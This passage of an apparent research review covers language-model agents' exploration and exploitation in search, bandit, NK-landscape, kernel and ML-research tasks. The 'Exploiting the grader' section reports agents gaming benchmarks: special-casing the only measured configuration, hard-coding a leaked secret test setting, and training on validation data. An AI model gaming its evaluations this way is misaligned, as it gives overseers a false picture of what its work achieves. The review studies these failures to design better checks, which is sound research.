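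In TreeSearch, the model explores a 772-node tree and may query only nodes next to those it already knows. Six branches leave the root, and each splits into five long chains. Three branches are traps. A trap branch starts at 2, gains 1 at each of the next six steps, and then gains 1 only every four steps, so it reaches 16 after 40 queries. A good branch starts at 1 but gains 4 at every step, and reaches the maximum of 45 after 12 queries.

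This trap is shallow because a good chain is already ahead by 5 to 3 one step further in. A searcher could query all six branches, take one more step in each, and follow the best one to its end in 22 queries in total.

In MaxSatSearch, the model sets 15 true-or-false variables and learns how many of 120 hidden clauses its setting satisfies. A clause here is a group of variables that must all have the right values. Eighty of the clauses are copies of the same four-variable clause, and the other 40 don't involve those four variables. The copies make up two-thirds of the score, but getting three of the four variables right earns nothing, so the model can't tell from the score when it is getting closer.

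Of these tasks, MaxSatSearch is the most similar to an NK landscape. A setting that satisfies only the other 40 clauses scores 0.33. Such a setting is a local optimum if at least two of the four variables are wrong, which is true of 11 of the 15 wrong settings of those variables. Its escape depth can be as high as 4.

### Scores against simple rules

The scripted baselines search widely before they refine, or do both at once. The HillSearch baseline spreads 80% of its queries across the whole interval, then tries points near the best one. The MaxSatSearch baseline uses half its queries to try random settings, then flips variables in the best setting one at a time. The TreeSearch baseline picks the next node at random but favours nodes whose parent has a high value. The table gives average scores with 48 queries.

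| Searcher | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Scripted baseline | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

These averages combine successful and failed runs. If every HillSearch run ended on the narrow peak or the tallest decoy, GPT-5's 0.72 would mean it found the narrow peak about 63% of the time. Its 0.78 on MaxSatSearch means it satisfied the repeated clause in at least two-thirds of its runs. GPT-5 therefore avoided each trap in most runs, but less reliably than a simple rule did.

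GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and stronger models have appeared since, so its scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. More reasoning might have helped it, but the smaller models' results don't clearly suggest so. Medium reasoning lowered GPT-5 mini's score on all three tasks. With medium reasoning, GPT-5 nano's score rose from 0.31 to 0.48 on HillSearch but fell from 0.62 to 0.54 on MaxSatSearch.

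The ranking of the models is also uncertain, because each column comes from a single instance of the task. On a second HillSearch curve, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.85 instead of 0.41, and the baseline scored 0.89. The gap between the models and the baseline is better established, at least for one weak model. On 50 varied instances of each task, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.23, 0.66 and 0.42, while the baselines averaged 0.75, 0.92 and 0.77.

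The baselines have an advantage because the researchers built these tasks to reward wide exploration. On a smooth NK landscape, a rule that spent half its queries on random strings would waste most of them. The advantage doesn't depend on tuning the rule precisely, though. On the MaxSatSearch instance, the rule beat every model as long as at least 30% of its queries were random settings.

### Larger budgets

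*Failing to Explore* tested Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-5 mini over a range of query budgets and reports that models gain much less from extra queries than the baselines do. In TreeSearch, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.71 with 36 queries and 0.72 with 60.

GPT-5 is an exception, since its TreeSearch score rose from 0.58 to 0.77 over the same range. The layout of the tree may explain part of this increase. Following a trap chain to its end takes 40 queries, and then following a good chain takes another 12, so a searcher that enters a trap first can still reach the maximum with 60 queries, but not with 48.

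### Splitting the budget into separate runs

The researchers also divided the 48 queries among two, three or four independent runs and kept the best result. Splitting should not help an ideal searcher, because a single run could make the same 48 queries and could also use earlier answers to choose later queries. If splitting raises a model's score, its single run fell at least that far short of what the budget allowed.

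Splitting helped most models. With four runs of 12 queries, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 0.33 to 0.66 on HillSearch and from 0.45 to 0.63 on MaxSatSearch. GPT-5's largest gain was on TreeSearch, where a short calculation shows what was going wrong. The second column below gives the score a searcher would average if it picked one of the six branches at random and followed a single chain until it reached the end or ran out of queries.

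| TreeSearch runs | Random-branch rule | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run of 48 queries | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 2 runs of 24 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| 3 runs of 16 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 4 runs of 12 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

The rule makes no use of information gained during the search, yet it scores close to most of the models. Splitting helps because it gives the searcher several random picks instead of one, but it stops helping when the runs are too short to reach the end of a good chain. With 36 queries split into four runs of nine, the rule's score drops to 0.70, compared with 0.71 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.65 for GPT-5.

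The recorded runs of Qwen2.5-7B support the idea that the models behaved like the rule, which matching scores alone don't prove. In almost all the episodes the study shows, the model went straight down whichever branch it entered. Qwen3-4B must have searched differently, because it scored 0.91 in a single run and 0.85 when its queries were split in two.

*Failing to Explore* also works out when splitting the query budget across independent runs should raise the chance of success. Suppose a run with a fraction x of the full budget succeeds with probability q(x) = cx^α, where α is between 0 and 1, so that doubling the queries less than doubles the chance. If α = 0.5 and one full run succeeds 30% of the time, a run with a quarter of the budget succeeds 15% of the time, and at least one of four such runs succeeds 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48%, of the time. If the full run succeeds 95% of the time, splitting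 it into four lowers the chance of success to 92%.

So the remedy suits searchers that usually fail. GPT-5 already did fairly well on MaxSatSearch, with a score of 0.78. Its score rose to 0.82 with two runs but fell to 0.74 with three and 0.76 with four. These changes are small compared with the uncertainty of the estimates.

### Replacing the history with a summary

The second remedy was to delete the history at regular intervals and continue from a summary. The researchers tested it only on Qwen2.5-7B. With the best interval for each task, the model's score rose from 0.33 to 0.62 on HillSearch, from 0.71 to 0.82 on TreeSearch and from 0.45 to 0.66 on MaxSatSearch.

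The summaries shortened the history and contained no new data, but they also described the model as a new agent taking over from a previous one. The HillSearch version listed the unexplored gaps in the interval and included a question about whether the previous agent had got stuck on a local maximum. The TreeSearch version included advice against blindly continuing the last path.

The improvement could therefore come from the shorter context, the list of gaps or the advice, and the experiment doesn't separate them. In Wellocate, a plain running summary barely changed how often models repeated measurements, but a list of untried strings changed it a lot, so the list of gaps is a likely cause here too.

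### Exploring and exploiting as separate skills

*Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* makes a distinction similar to the one between exploration loss and selection loss in Wellocate. It studies agents in grids of rooms and in mazes. The agent moves between rooms and can collect up to three balls of different values per episode. The layout stays the same between episodes, and the agent's instructions are to gather information about the balls.

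After each episode, a program calculates the highest return possible from what the agent has seen so far. The exploration gap is how far this falls short of the highest return in the whole environment. The exploitation gap is how far the agent's own return falls short of what was possible from what it had seen. The researchers varied the size of the environment and tested eleven models from 2024 or earlier.

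In the room grids, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 38% of the maximum return in the last episode, compared with 43% for o1-mini, but it explored less. Its exploration gap was 0.29, against 0.06 for o1-mini, and it had visited 58% of the grid, against 88%. It had mostly gone back to balls it already knew, although its task was to explore. An agent moving at random had an exploration gap of 0.32, and only o1-mini, Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Pro did clearly better than that. All the models had their largest gaps in the mazes.

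The same study found that 86% to 95% of the models' moves repeated a move they had already made from the same place. Most of this repetition comes from the environment, although it resembles the heavy re-testing in Wellocate. Every episode starts in the same room, so an agent has to pass through familiar rooms to reach new ones. With random movement, 89% of moves were repeats.

Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested exploration and exploitation in separate tasks and found models better at exploring. In the exploitation tests, a model saw a record of past rewards and had to pick the best option. When the options were five buttons and the model had no other information, GPT-5 mini always chose correctly, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often chose wrongly, especially when the record was long or the best two buttons had similar rewards.

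In the harder tests, the best button depended on numbers shown on a screen. The GPT-5 models generally did better than GPT-4 models of similar size, but GPT-4 did better than GPT-5.2 when it could run code. None did better than linear regression, which had an advantage because the true relationship was linear. In a text version with a non-linear relationship, regression chose correctly only 70% of the time but still beat every model configuration tested.

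To study exploration, Harris and Slivkins asked older models to suggest a few candidates from a huge set, which an ordinary algorithm then tested. Over 1,000 rounds of film recommendations, the algorithm got a total reward of 735 with ten films suggested by Mistral-7B, 672 with ten suggested by Qwen-2.5, and 570 with ten random films. GPT-4o also did well at proposing titles for research papers from their abstracts.

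In these tests, exploration means using general knowledge to make good first guesses. The model gets no results before making its suggestions, so the tests don't show whether it would change direction after a poor result. NK strings have no meaning to base such guesses on. To find a distant peak, a model has to infer from its results which settings work well together. This is closer to what the exploitation tests measure. A model may therefore stay on a low peak because it can't infer where a higher one is, even if it tries distant strings.

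### Early commitment

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how long models keep exploring two options. In each of 50 rounds, a model gave an arithmetic question to one of two simulated peers. In the main test, one peer answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. The model saw both peers' records and was told that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored.

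Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each tended to choose the same peer in nearly all 50 rounds, often the worse one. GPT-5 explored somewhat more in some versions of the test. For comparison, Choi and colleagues ran an upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule, which adds to each option's average a bonus that shrinks as the option is tried more. UCB usually favoured the better peer and kept checking the other.

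Even a good searcher can choose the worse peer here. If it gave each peer 25 questions, the worse one would still have the better record about a quarter of the time. The mistake is to stop collecting evidence after a few rounds. Using the worse peer throughout also gives only five fewer correct answers out of 50, on average, than using the better one.

A follow-up with Qwen2.5-7B, in which the two peers had success rates of 60% and 40%, suggests why the model commits early. With the ordinary prompt, the model was mostly choosing the worse peer by the end of 50% of runs, which is no better than chance. This share fell to 23% when the prompt included the UCB formula, and to zero when a calculator supplied the UCB scores. The model could follow a sound exploration rule but didn't adopt one by itself, and it made errors when it had to do the calculation.

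Early commitment also appeared when models worked in groups. In one test, four models could consult each other on difficult science questions, and GPT-5 chose Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions. In another, ten agents each held a different passage, and which agents held useful passages changed from question to question. Agents that used their own reading of the record to choose whom to consult did worse than agents that chose at random.

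### When models explore too much

Other bandit experiments found the opposite problem. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* gave the same two tasks to people and to models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. One task had two options with fixed average payoffs, and each game lasted ten rounds. The other had four options whose average payoffs drifted over 300 rounds.

The researchers described each player's choices with a model in which the probability of choosing option k is proportional to

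exp(β × [Qₖ + φSₖ + ρRₖ])

Qₖ is the player's estimated payoff for option k, and Sₖ is the uncertainty of that estimate. Rₖ is 1 if the player chose option k in the previous round and 0 otherwise. A low β means random exploration, in which choices depend only loosely on estimated payoffs. A positive φ means directed exploration, in which the player seeks out options it knows little about. A positive ρ means the player tends to repeat its last choice.

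Without a thinking step, the models explored more randomly than people and showed little directed exploration. In the two-option task, thinking before answering generally made their exploration more like people's. In the drifting task, the basic models tended to avoid uncertain options, with φ staying negative even when the prompt asked them to think aloud. People had the lowest losses in that task, but thinking brought some models close to them.

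A longer version of the two-option task measured how quickly each model reduced its exploration as it gained experience. On this scale, 0 means no reduction and 0.5 is the theoretical optimum. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored near 0, so they kept exploring too much. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 0.29 to 0.39 when allowed to think. Only o3-mini scored above 0.5, so it reduced its exploration too quickly.

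How much a language model explores depends on the model, on whether it reasons first, and probably on how the task presents its history, so language models don't have a general tendency to explore too little. Choi and colleagues gave success counts and percentages for each peer, which make an early leader easy to see. This study instead listed every past choice and payoff.

### Which failures would look like a local-optimum trap

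These habits would produce different records on an NK landscape with exact scores. The table applies when the experimenter can check every neighbour of the final string.

| Habit | Likely record on an NK landscape | Stuck on a local optimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Refining one solution, as in MaxSatSearch | Small changes to the best string, continuing after all its neighbours have failed | Yes |
| Following the first branch, as in TreeSearch | An uphill walk whose end depends on where it started | Yes, if the budget lasts to the top |
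| Re-testing, as in Wellocate | Few different strings, with better neighbours untried | Usually not |
| Early commitment, as with the two peers | The same string again and again after a few trials | Usually not |
| Random exploration, as in the basic models on bandits | Large changes throughout, with little refinement | Usually not |

Re-testing and early commitment would be hard to tell apart, because both produce repeated strings. Varying the noise in the scores, as Karim and Keon did, would help, because less noise should reduce the repeats made to check a string but not those caused by early commitment.

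Ending on a peak doesn't show that a searcher got stuck there either, because it can land on a peak by chance. Suppose a searcher tries 20 random strings with N=10 and keeps the best. At K=0, that string is the only peak about 2% of the time. At K=9, it is a peak about two-thirds of the time, because it only has to beat about ten untried neighbours as well. An experimenter who only counted peaks would conclude that ruggedness had trapped this searcher, although it never made a local move. The search distances would reveal the mistake because they would average about five.

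## Evidence from optimisation and research tasks with real content

Language models also tend to stay near their best answer so far on tasks where they can use prior knowledge, but on these tasks searching nearby often works well enough. With knowledge of the field, a model can start close to a good solution or change interacting settings together. The same knowledge can worsen results when a task only looks familiar. On most realistic tasks, the score an agent optimises is also only a proxy for the real goal.

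### Search with and without useful knowledge

In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models (gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) 50 trials to find the lowest point of a hidden function. The models saw only the allowed range and the results of their own trials, so they had little besides general knowledge of optimisation to draw on. For comparison, the researchers ran CMA-ES, a standard algorithm that draws trial points from a bell-shaped distribution, which it moves and reshapes as results come in. The table shows averages over the three models. Coverage is the share of the search area that the trials probed.

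| Hidden functions | Problems won, model against CMA-ES | Coverage, model | Coverage, CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random formulas, 2 variables | 82 to 18 | 35% | 45% |
| Physical systems, 2 variables | 40 to 60 | 22% | 71% |
| Standard benchmark, 2 variables | 26 to 22 | 26% | 37% |
| Standard benchmark, 5 variables | 13 to 35 | 20% | 41% |

The models also moved in much straighter lines. The straight-line distance from their first trial to their last was 53% to 68% of the length of their path, compared with 11% to 18% for CMA-ES and about 14% for a random walk. Redko and colleagues conclude that the models are greedy. They argue that greedy search works on the random formulas, which have many good low points, and fails on the physical systems, where the best point is isolated.

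That account doesn't fit every model. On the random formulas, which supposedly reward greedy search, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best result, winning 89 of 100 problems, yet it searched 71% of the area, more than CMA-ES did. gpt-oss-120b searched the least, covering 11%, and won 78.

It is also unclear how often the models were stuck. On the physical systems, they found their best point on trial 46 of 50 on average, so a typical run was still improving near the end. It may have been approaching a much better point or making ever finer adjustments near a poor local minimum. These are hard to tell apart on a continuous function, but on an NK landscape you can tell whether a string is a local optimum by checking its neighbours.

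Redko and colleagues forced the models to explore by placing them inside a tree search that spread trials widely. Coverage rose to between 79% and 96%, but the plain models still won more problems on all four sets. A hybrid called Centaur lets the model override some of CMA-ES's proposals, and CMA-ES then learns from the results. Centaur beat the plain models by 67 to 33 on the physical systems and by 38 to 10 on the five-variable benchmark.

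The same researchers then tested agents on writing kernels, a task on which models have extensive relevant knowledge. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. Over up to five rounds, an agent wrote a kernel, received feedback on its correctness and speed, and revised it. The researchers compared this method with MetaSchedule, a conventional search program that learns from measured speeds which variants to try next.

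On the benchmark's original input sizes, the agent roughly matched MetaSchedule. On much smaller inputs, which are less common in practice, MetaSchedule produced the faster kernel in 65% to 71% of cases. Redko and colleagues suggest that the models default to settings that suit common sizes. A separate test supports this: when asked for kernels for ten input sizes, the models used much the same settings for all of them. In matrix multiplication, three values accounted for up to 78% of the kernels. Telling the models to consider the input size made no difference, and their fixed choices made kernels up to 1.76 times slower than the best settings did.

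A model like this keeps returning to the same region even though the landscape doesn't trap it there, and better settings may be one change away. An experimenter who saw only that the kernels had stopped getting faster could easily mistake this behaviour for being stuck at a local optimum.

Feedback could even make the latest version worse. On one set of small kernels, the share of gpt-oss-120b's attempts that worked rose from 33% to 44% over five rounds in CUDA, the most familiar language for this job. In TVM IR, which is much rarer in public code, it fell from 65% to 35%. Unfamiliarity may explain the drop, but in TVM IR the agent also started from a working program and had to speed it up, so every revision risked breaking something. An agent that keeps its best version can still use it if a later revision fails.

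### Why local refinement can be enough

*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* found that staying close to good solutions was associated with success. The study tested 15 models, mostly from 2024, on eight tasks, including planning routes between cities, improving prompts and finding equations that fit data. Each run lasted 30 generations of ten candidates, and the models built new candidates from the best fifth of the existing ones.

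Models that gave better answers without any search tended to get higher final scores. But the share of generations that improved on the best result so far explained about twice as much of the variation in those scores. The average novelty of a model's candidates explained almost none of it, although novel candidates raised the chance of an improvement when the search stayed concentrated around good solutions.

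Part of the link between frequent improvements and a high final score is automatic, since the final score is the sum of the improvements. Selecting parents from the best fifth also favours models that refine. The researchers tested the link more directly by mixing models within a run to change how much the run refined, and performance changed in the direction they expected.

Local refinement succeeded even though the landscapes were not smooth. *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) maps searches in which models write and improve algorithms. It covers six models and six tasks, with up to 2,000 candidates per run, and treats two algorithms as neighbours if the model produced one from the other. The landscapes were rugged, especially for routing and packing problems, but many of the local optima had similar scores, so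 a search that stopped at one of these would lose little. In most of these tasks, about 80% of the algorithms scored in the best fifth of the range.

By contrast, when the task was to find a formula for bacterial growth, 98% of the candidates were far from the best one, because a small change to a formula can alter its output completely.

These maps can't show that an algorithm is a peak, because they contain only the neighbours that a model happened to write, and another model might have written a better one. Ruggedness in this kind of search depends on the model as well as the task, unlike K, which is a property of the landscape alone.

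*Greedy Is a Strong Default* (Li, 2026) directly tested whether a method for escaping local optima helps. Claude Opus 4.6 read the results of each trial and proposed changes. Under the greedy rule, the system kept only improvements. Under simulated annealing, it also accepted a loss of size Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T falls each round, so the system becomes less likely to accept a given loss as the search goes on.

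When the task was to write rules for classifying breast tumours, greedy search averaged 95.9% accuracy on the test data after 3.3 rounds, and annealing averaged 94.1% after 6.7. Averaged over three runs each, the difference is two of the 114 test cases. On a task with twelve settings to tune, annealing, parallel proposals and a second model did no better than greedy search and needed two to three times as many evaluations.

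Annealing had little chance to work here. At the starting temperature on the tumour task, the system accepted a loss of one validation case 85% of the time. By the formula, it would still have accepted such a loss about a quarter of the time in round seven, when a typical run was ending. Simulated annealing needs slow cooling to find the best solution reliably. The result is good evidence that annealing isn't worthwhile in a short search, but weaker evidence that there were no local optima to escape.

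When the task was to fine-tune a small language model, the first round raised validation accuracy by 3.9 to 4.5 percentage points, the second added 0.3 to 0.5, and then progress stopped. The second round changed five of the eight settings together, because a higher effective learning rate needed stronger safeguards against overfitting. The search was therefore greedy in that it accepted only improvements, but it could change several settings in one step. A search that changed one setting at a time might have rejected each of those changes on its own.

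Li argues that the model's knowledge confines its proposals to a region with only one peak, where annealing would not help. This fits the finding that separate runs often ended with nearly the same settings. If Li is right, no variant of the search would find a higher peak outside that region.

One run does look stuck on a local optimum. On an image-classification task with 16 settings, two of the three greedy runs reached identical settings and 85.8% accuracy. The third kept its original training algorithm and ended at 84.1%, below its starting accuracy of 84.5%. It stopped after two rounds without an improvement, or at most six failed proposals, so it may have stopped before trying the change that the other two runs found.

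The best-neighbour rule can look excellent in one study and poor in another, depending on where the search starts. In the three-choice landscape, it reaches the top only from the half of the starting strings that have at least two ones. A model whose knowledge led it to start with one of these would never need to leave a peak, while a model that searched in the same way but whose experience favoured zeros would always get stuck. Li's tasks resemble the first case, and the kernels for unusual input sizes resemble the second.

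### Agents that do machine-learning research

Greedy search also does surprisingly well on research tasks, even though they take longer and leave more room for a poor early choice. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning problems, and a simple greedy hill climber nearly matched the best agent, which used tree search. The paper's analysis suggests that greedy search works better where many changes would help, and that broader search works better where few would. An agent that switched to broader exploration when its progress stalled outperformed all six.

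The evidence on diversity is mixed. Agents that explored broadly did better on *FML-bench* (2025), an earlier version of the benchmark with eight problems. In the 2026 version, the diversity of an agent's solutions was not significantly linked to its final performance.

In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested whether many separate attempts are enough. They used 30 tasks from MLE-bench, a benchmark built from past Kaggle data-science competitions, and ranked each result against the human entries. Eight agents worked in parallel, either starting each attempt from scratch or improving and combining solutions from a shared pool. After 24 hours, the separate attempts beat 64.0% of the human entries on average, and the shared pool beat 71.8%. Another 48 hours added 1.2 percentage points for the separate attempts and 4.2 for the shared pool.

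Fresh starts helped models on the abstract tasks in *Failing to Explore*, where a single run could commit to the wrong branch. In the competitions, a good solution takes many rounds of improvement, and an agent that keeps starting again loses its earlier improvements. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also found that eight agents with a shared pool did better than one agent with the same total computing time. They attribute this to avoiding local optima, although they didn't identify the optima that trapped the single agent.

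Some recent models search research problems more efficiently than specialists do. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Each run had up to 40 hours on one GPU. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding agent and budget, and the best expert attempt on each task served as the standard.

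Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An efficiency of 2 means that a model needs half the computing time to reach the same score. Efficiency measures how fast a model improves its score, but not how close it gets to the best achievable one. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks on which the best achievable score is far above what experts reach, so Opus 5.5 could beat the experts and still stop well short of the best solution.

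Older models stalled much as they did on the abstract tasks. OpenAI's o1, for example, often struggled to improve much on its first solution and typically tried different settings for it instead. Newer models kept improving their solutions for longer. In the last quarter of the computing budget, 21% of GPT-5's runs still improved their chosen solution, compared with 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's.

Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 final solutions by how far they departed from published methods, and it found none with a newly invented component. Most solutions from the weaker runs tuned a known recipe, while most from runs at least half as efficient as the experts combined several known methods, as did 72% of the experts' own solutions. Combining methods is closer to exchanging whole blocks between strings than to changing one position at a time, and it depends on knowing which parts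 are good before the search begins.

The models were weaker at judging whether a result was due to chance. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, while several models in Karim and Keon's simulated laboratory repeated experiments too often, which used up most of their budget.

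### A validation score as a proxy

In most machine-learning research, the score an agent sees is a proxy. The agent compares its solutions on validation data, but the goal is to perform well on other data, which a hidden test set represents. If the agent keeps choosing whatever scores best on the validation data, it may end up with a solution that suits those particular examples. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that the gap between validation and true performance could in principle become large, and examines what keeps it small in ordinary research.

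In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) measured how much this gap reduced agents' performance on 22 of the MLE-bench competitions. Their agents, which mostly used the DeepSeek R1 model, won medals in roughly 40% to 47% of attempts. Over a 24-hour run, a greedy agent's validation scores kept rising while its test results levelled off and fell slightly.

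The researchers then let the agents use test scores instead of validation scores throughout the search. The medal rate rose by 9.4 percentage points for tree search, 12.4 for evolutionary search, and 15.0 and 16.6 for two greedy agents. When the agents searched by validation score and only the final choice among their solutions used test scores, the medal rate still rose by 9 to 13 points.

Changing the final choice of solution closed the whole gap for tree search and evolutionary search, and more than 60% of it for the greedy agents. The tree search and evolutionary agents had usually found a better solution than the one they submitted, so the proxy hurt their results at the final choice. The rest of the greedy agents' gap came from the search itself, because a misleading validation score had also determined which solutions they went on to improve.

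These figures somewhat overstate what a better proxy could achieve, because choosing the solution with the highest test score partly rewards luck on that test set. A more practical remedy was to submit the three solutions with the best validation scores and count the best of them, which gained about 10 points.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues traced most of the decline in long runs to unreliable scoring, whereas Toledo and colleagues had earlier described the problem as overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues first reproduced the decline. When agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores, their average rank fell from 56.8% after 24 hours to 56.3% after 72. They then fixed the validation data in advance, hid the answers from the agents and calculated the scores separately. With these changes, the average rank rose from 71.8% after 24 hours to 76.0% after 72.

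Choosing the final solution on fresh data made very little difference, although it should have helped if the agents had been fitting their solutions to the particular validation examples. The solutions chosen this way still scored about 4 percentage points below those chosen by test score. The agents therefore seem to have been misled mainly by lucky splits of the data and by faulty scoring code, but overfitting could still become a problem as agents get more computing time.

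Faulty scoring can also trap an agent. In some runs, a bug gave a solution a perfect validation score whatever the data, and the search made no further progress. The agent was already at the highest point of the proxy, so more exploration would not have helped. A lucky data split has a milder effect. It inflates a solution's score, and because the score isn't measured again, the agent keeps building on a solution that it would have dropped after a second measurement.

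Sometimes an agent has to build its own proxy. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the model had no validation data and didn't know how they would score its result. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to what it guessed the hidden data would be. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of the task's training data, and the resulting scores were often poor predictors of its real performance.

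### Exploiting the grader

A solution can also score well by exploiting how the grader works. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, found many such cases among kernels written by Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The greedy search kept a new kernel only if it scored higher on a few configurations, such as particular input sizes. Gallego then tested the final kernel on a configuration the search had not used.

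In 53 runs, the final kernel was at least 5% faster than the original on the measured configurations. In 16 of these, the gain didn't carry over to the new configuration. Ten of the 16 were slower than the original there, some by only a few per cent, two gave wrong results, and four ran at about the original speed.

In nine of the 16 cases, the model tuned the code for the measured configurations and neglected the rest. Opus 4.7, for example, added a fast path for polynomials of degree 2, the only degree the benchmark measured. The kernel became 8.14 times faster on the measured cases but 10% slower at degree 3, although the instructions required code that worked for configurations in general. Gallego attributes two other failures to errors in code that the benchmark never ran, and three to methods that happened to suit the measured data. The last two kernels made real improvements, but hardware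 limits prevented any gain on the new configuration.

Nobody had told the models to game the benchmark, and the result alone doesn't show whether a model meant to. In one case, Opus 4.7 rewrote a shared piece of code, making it twice as fast on the measured configurations but three times slower on the new, unmeasured one. Its reasoning over ten rounds never mentioned that configuration. A search that rewards only measured speed will keep such a change regardless of why the model made it.

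Three of the task descriptions accidentally revealed the secret test configuration, and four winning kernels contained code written specifically for it. All four passed the final test, so they aren't among the 16 failures. When Gallego removed the information and reran the searches, the special code disappeared.

Gallego also shows mathematically that if each round of such a search reveals only whether the new candidate beat the old one, the maximum inflation of the score after k rounds on N test cases grows in proportion to √(k/N). Reaching this maximum requires solutions that can recognise individual test cases and treat them differently. A kernel can do that easily, because it reads the configuration when it runs and the benchmark measures only a few configurations. Doing so is much harder for an agent that faces many validation examples with hidden answers, which may be why Hambardzumyan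 and colleagues found so little overfitting.

These kernels raised the proxy without altering the grader, but an agent can also break the rules that make the score meaningful. In *TasteVal*, the most common violation was training on the validation data, after which a high validation score no longer shows that a solution works on new examples. Jaffe and Sherburn had a separate AI agent audit every run and checked its findings by hand. They found no such violation in the final submissions of four leading models, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.0. They credit this partly to prompts and test environments they had designed to discourage cheating.

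These failures require different checks. An agent stuck on a low peak of the proxy has a modest score, and further search can find a solution with a higher one. If the agent has exploited a weak proxy, an untouched copy of the grader will give the same score, but the solution will do poorly on cases the grader doesn't cover. If the agent has altered the grader, the untouched copy will give a lower score. An agent that trained on the validation data can still score well on the untouched copy, because the copy contains the same examples, so the experimenter also has to look at how the agent produced its solution.

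## Whether an NK test can measure an agent's planning horizon

An ordinary NK test can't measure how far ahead an agent plans. An agent may stop on a local peak because it tried too few distant strings, because it couldn't work out which choices interact, or because it didn't look far enough ahead to accept a loss now for a larger gain later. Only the last is a short planning horizon, but all three can produce the same record of trials. A test that shows the agent the fitness tables and lets it change one choice per move comes much closer to isolating planning. No published study appears to have given language models such a test on an NK landscape.

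Some research uses the term "planning horizon" for how far ahead a model's internal state predicts the text it is about to write, rather than the number of future moves an agent considers. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that these predictions were more than 50% accurate only for the next two pieces of text, counting a hit anywhere in the top five guesses. This result concerns upcoming words and is not direct evidence about future payoffs.

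An experimenter can set up an NK test in at least three ways, and each leaves different explanations open when an agent stops on a low peak.

| Test | What the agent knows | What counts | Possible reasons for stopping on a low peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-string test | Scores of the strings it has tried | The best string it finds | Too little exploration, poor inference |
| Running-total test | Scores of the strings it has tried | The sum of all its scores | Too little exploration, poor inference, wrong beliefs about untried strings, a short horizon |
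| Open-table test | All the tables; it may change one choice per move | The sum of all its scores | Errors in calculation, a short horizon |

### When only the best string counts

In the best-string test, the agent can try any string at any time, so it never has to cross a valley, and a poor trial only uses up one trial. The tasks in *Failing to Explore* that allow free queries work this way. Looking ahead helps the agent only to choose informative trials, such as trying 100 and 110 in the three-choice example to work out the score of 111.

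How far an agent searches around a peak may not show its planning horizon, because the agent can run out of trials first. With N=10, there are 10 strings within one change of the peak, 55 within two and 175 within three. An agent with 24 trials, as in the alien game, can test all the single changes and then only 14 of the 45 pairs. If exactly one pair leads to a higher string, an agent that picks pairs at random finds it 31% of the time. An agent that would have gone on to try three changes at once never gets that far, so its record looks the same as that of an agent that would have stopped at two.

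A larger budget doesn't solve this. With 175 trials, the agent can test every configuration within three changes, but that is a sixth of the landscape. On a very rugged landscape, the same number of random trials would do about as well.

Inference also depends on the budget. Suppose N=10, K=1, scores are exact, and the agent knows that each position interacts with the next one on a ring. All 1,024 scores then follow from 21 numbers: an overall average, one effect for each position, and one interaction for each neighbouring pair. The agent can therefore calculate the whole landscape from 21 well-chosen trials. With adjacent partners and K well below N, the number of trials needed is 1 + N × 2^K, which is 41 at K=2 and 81 at K=3. An agent with 24 trials could deduce the best string with certainty at K=1, but would have to guess part of the answer at K=2. If its results are worse at K=2 than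 at K=1, the cause may be a lack of data.

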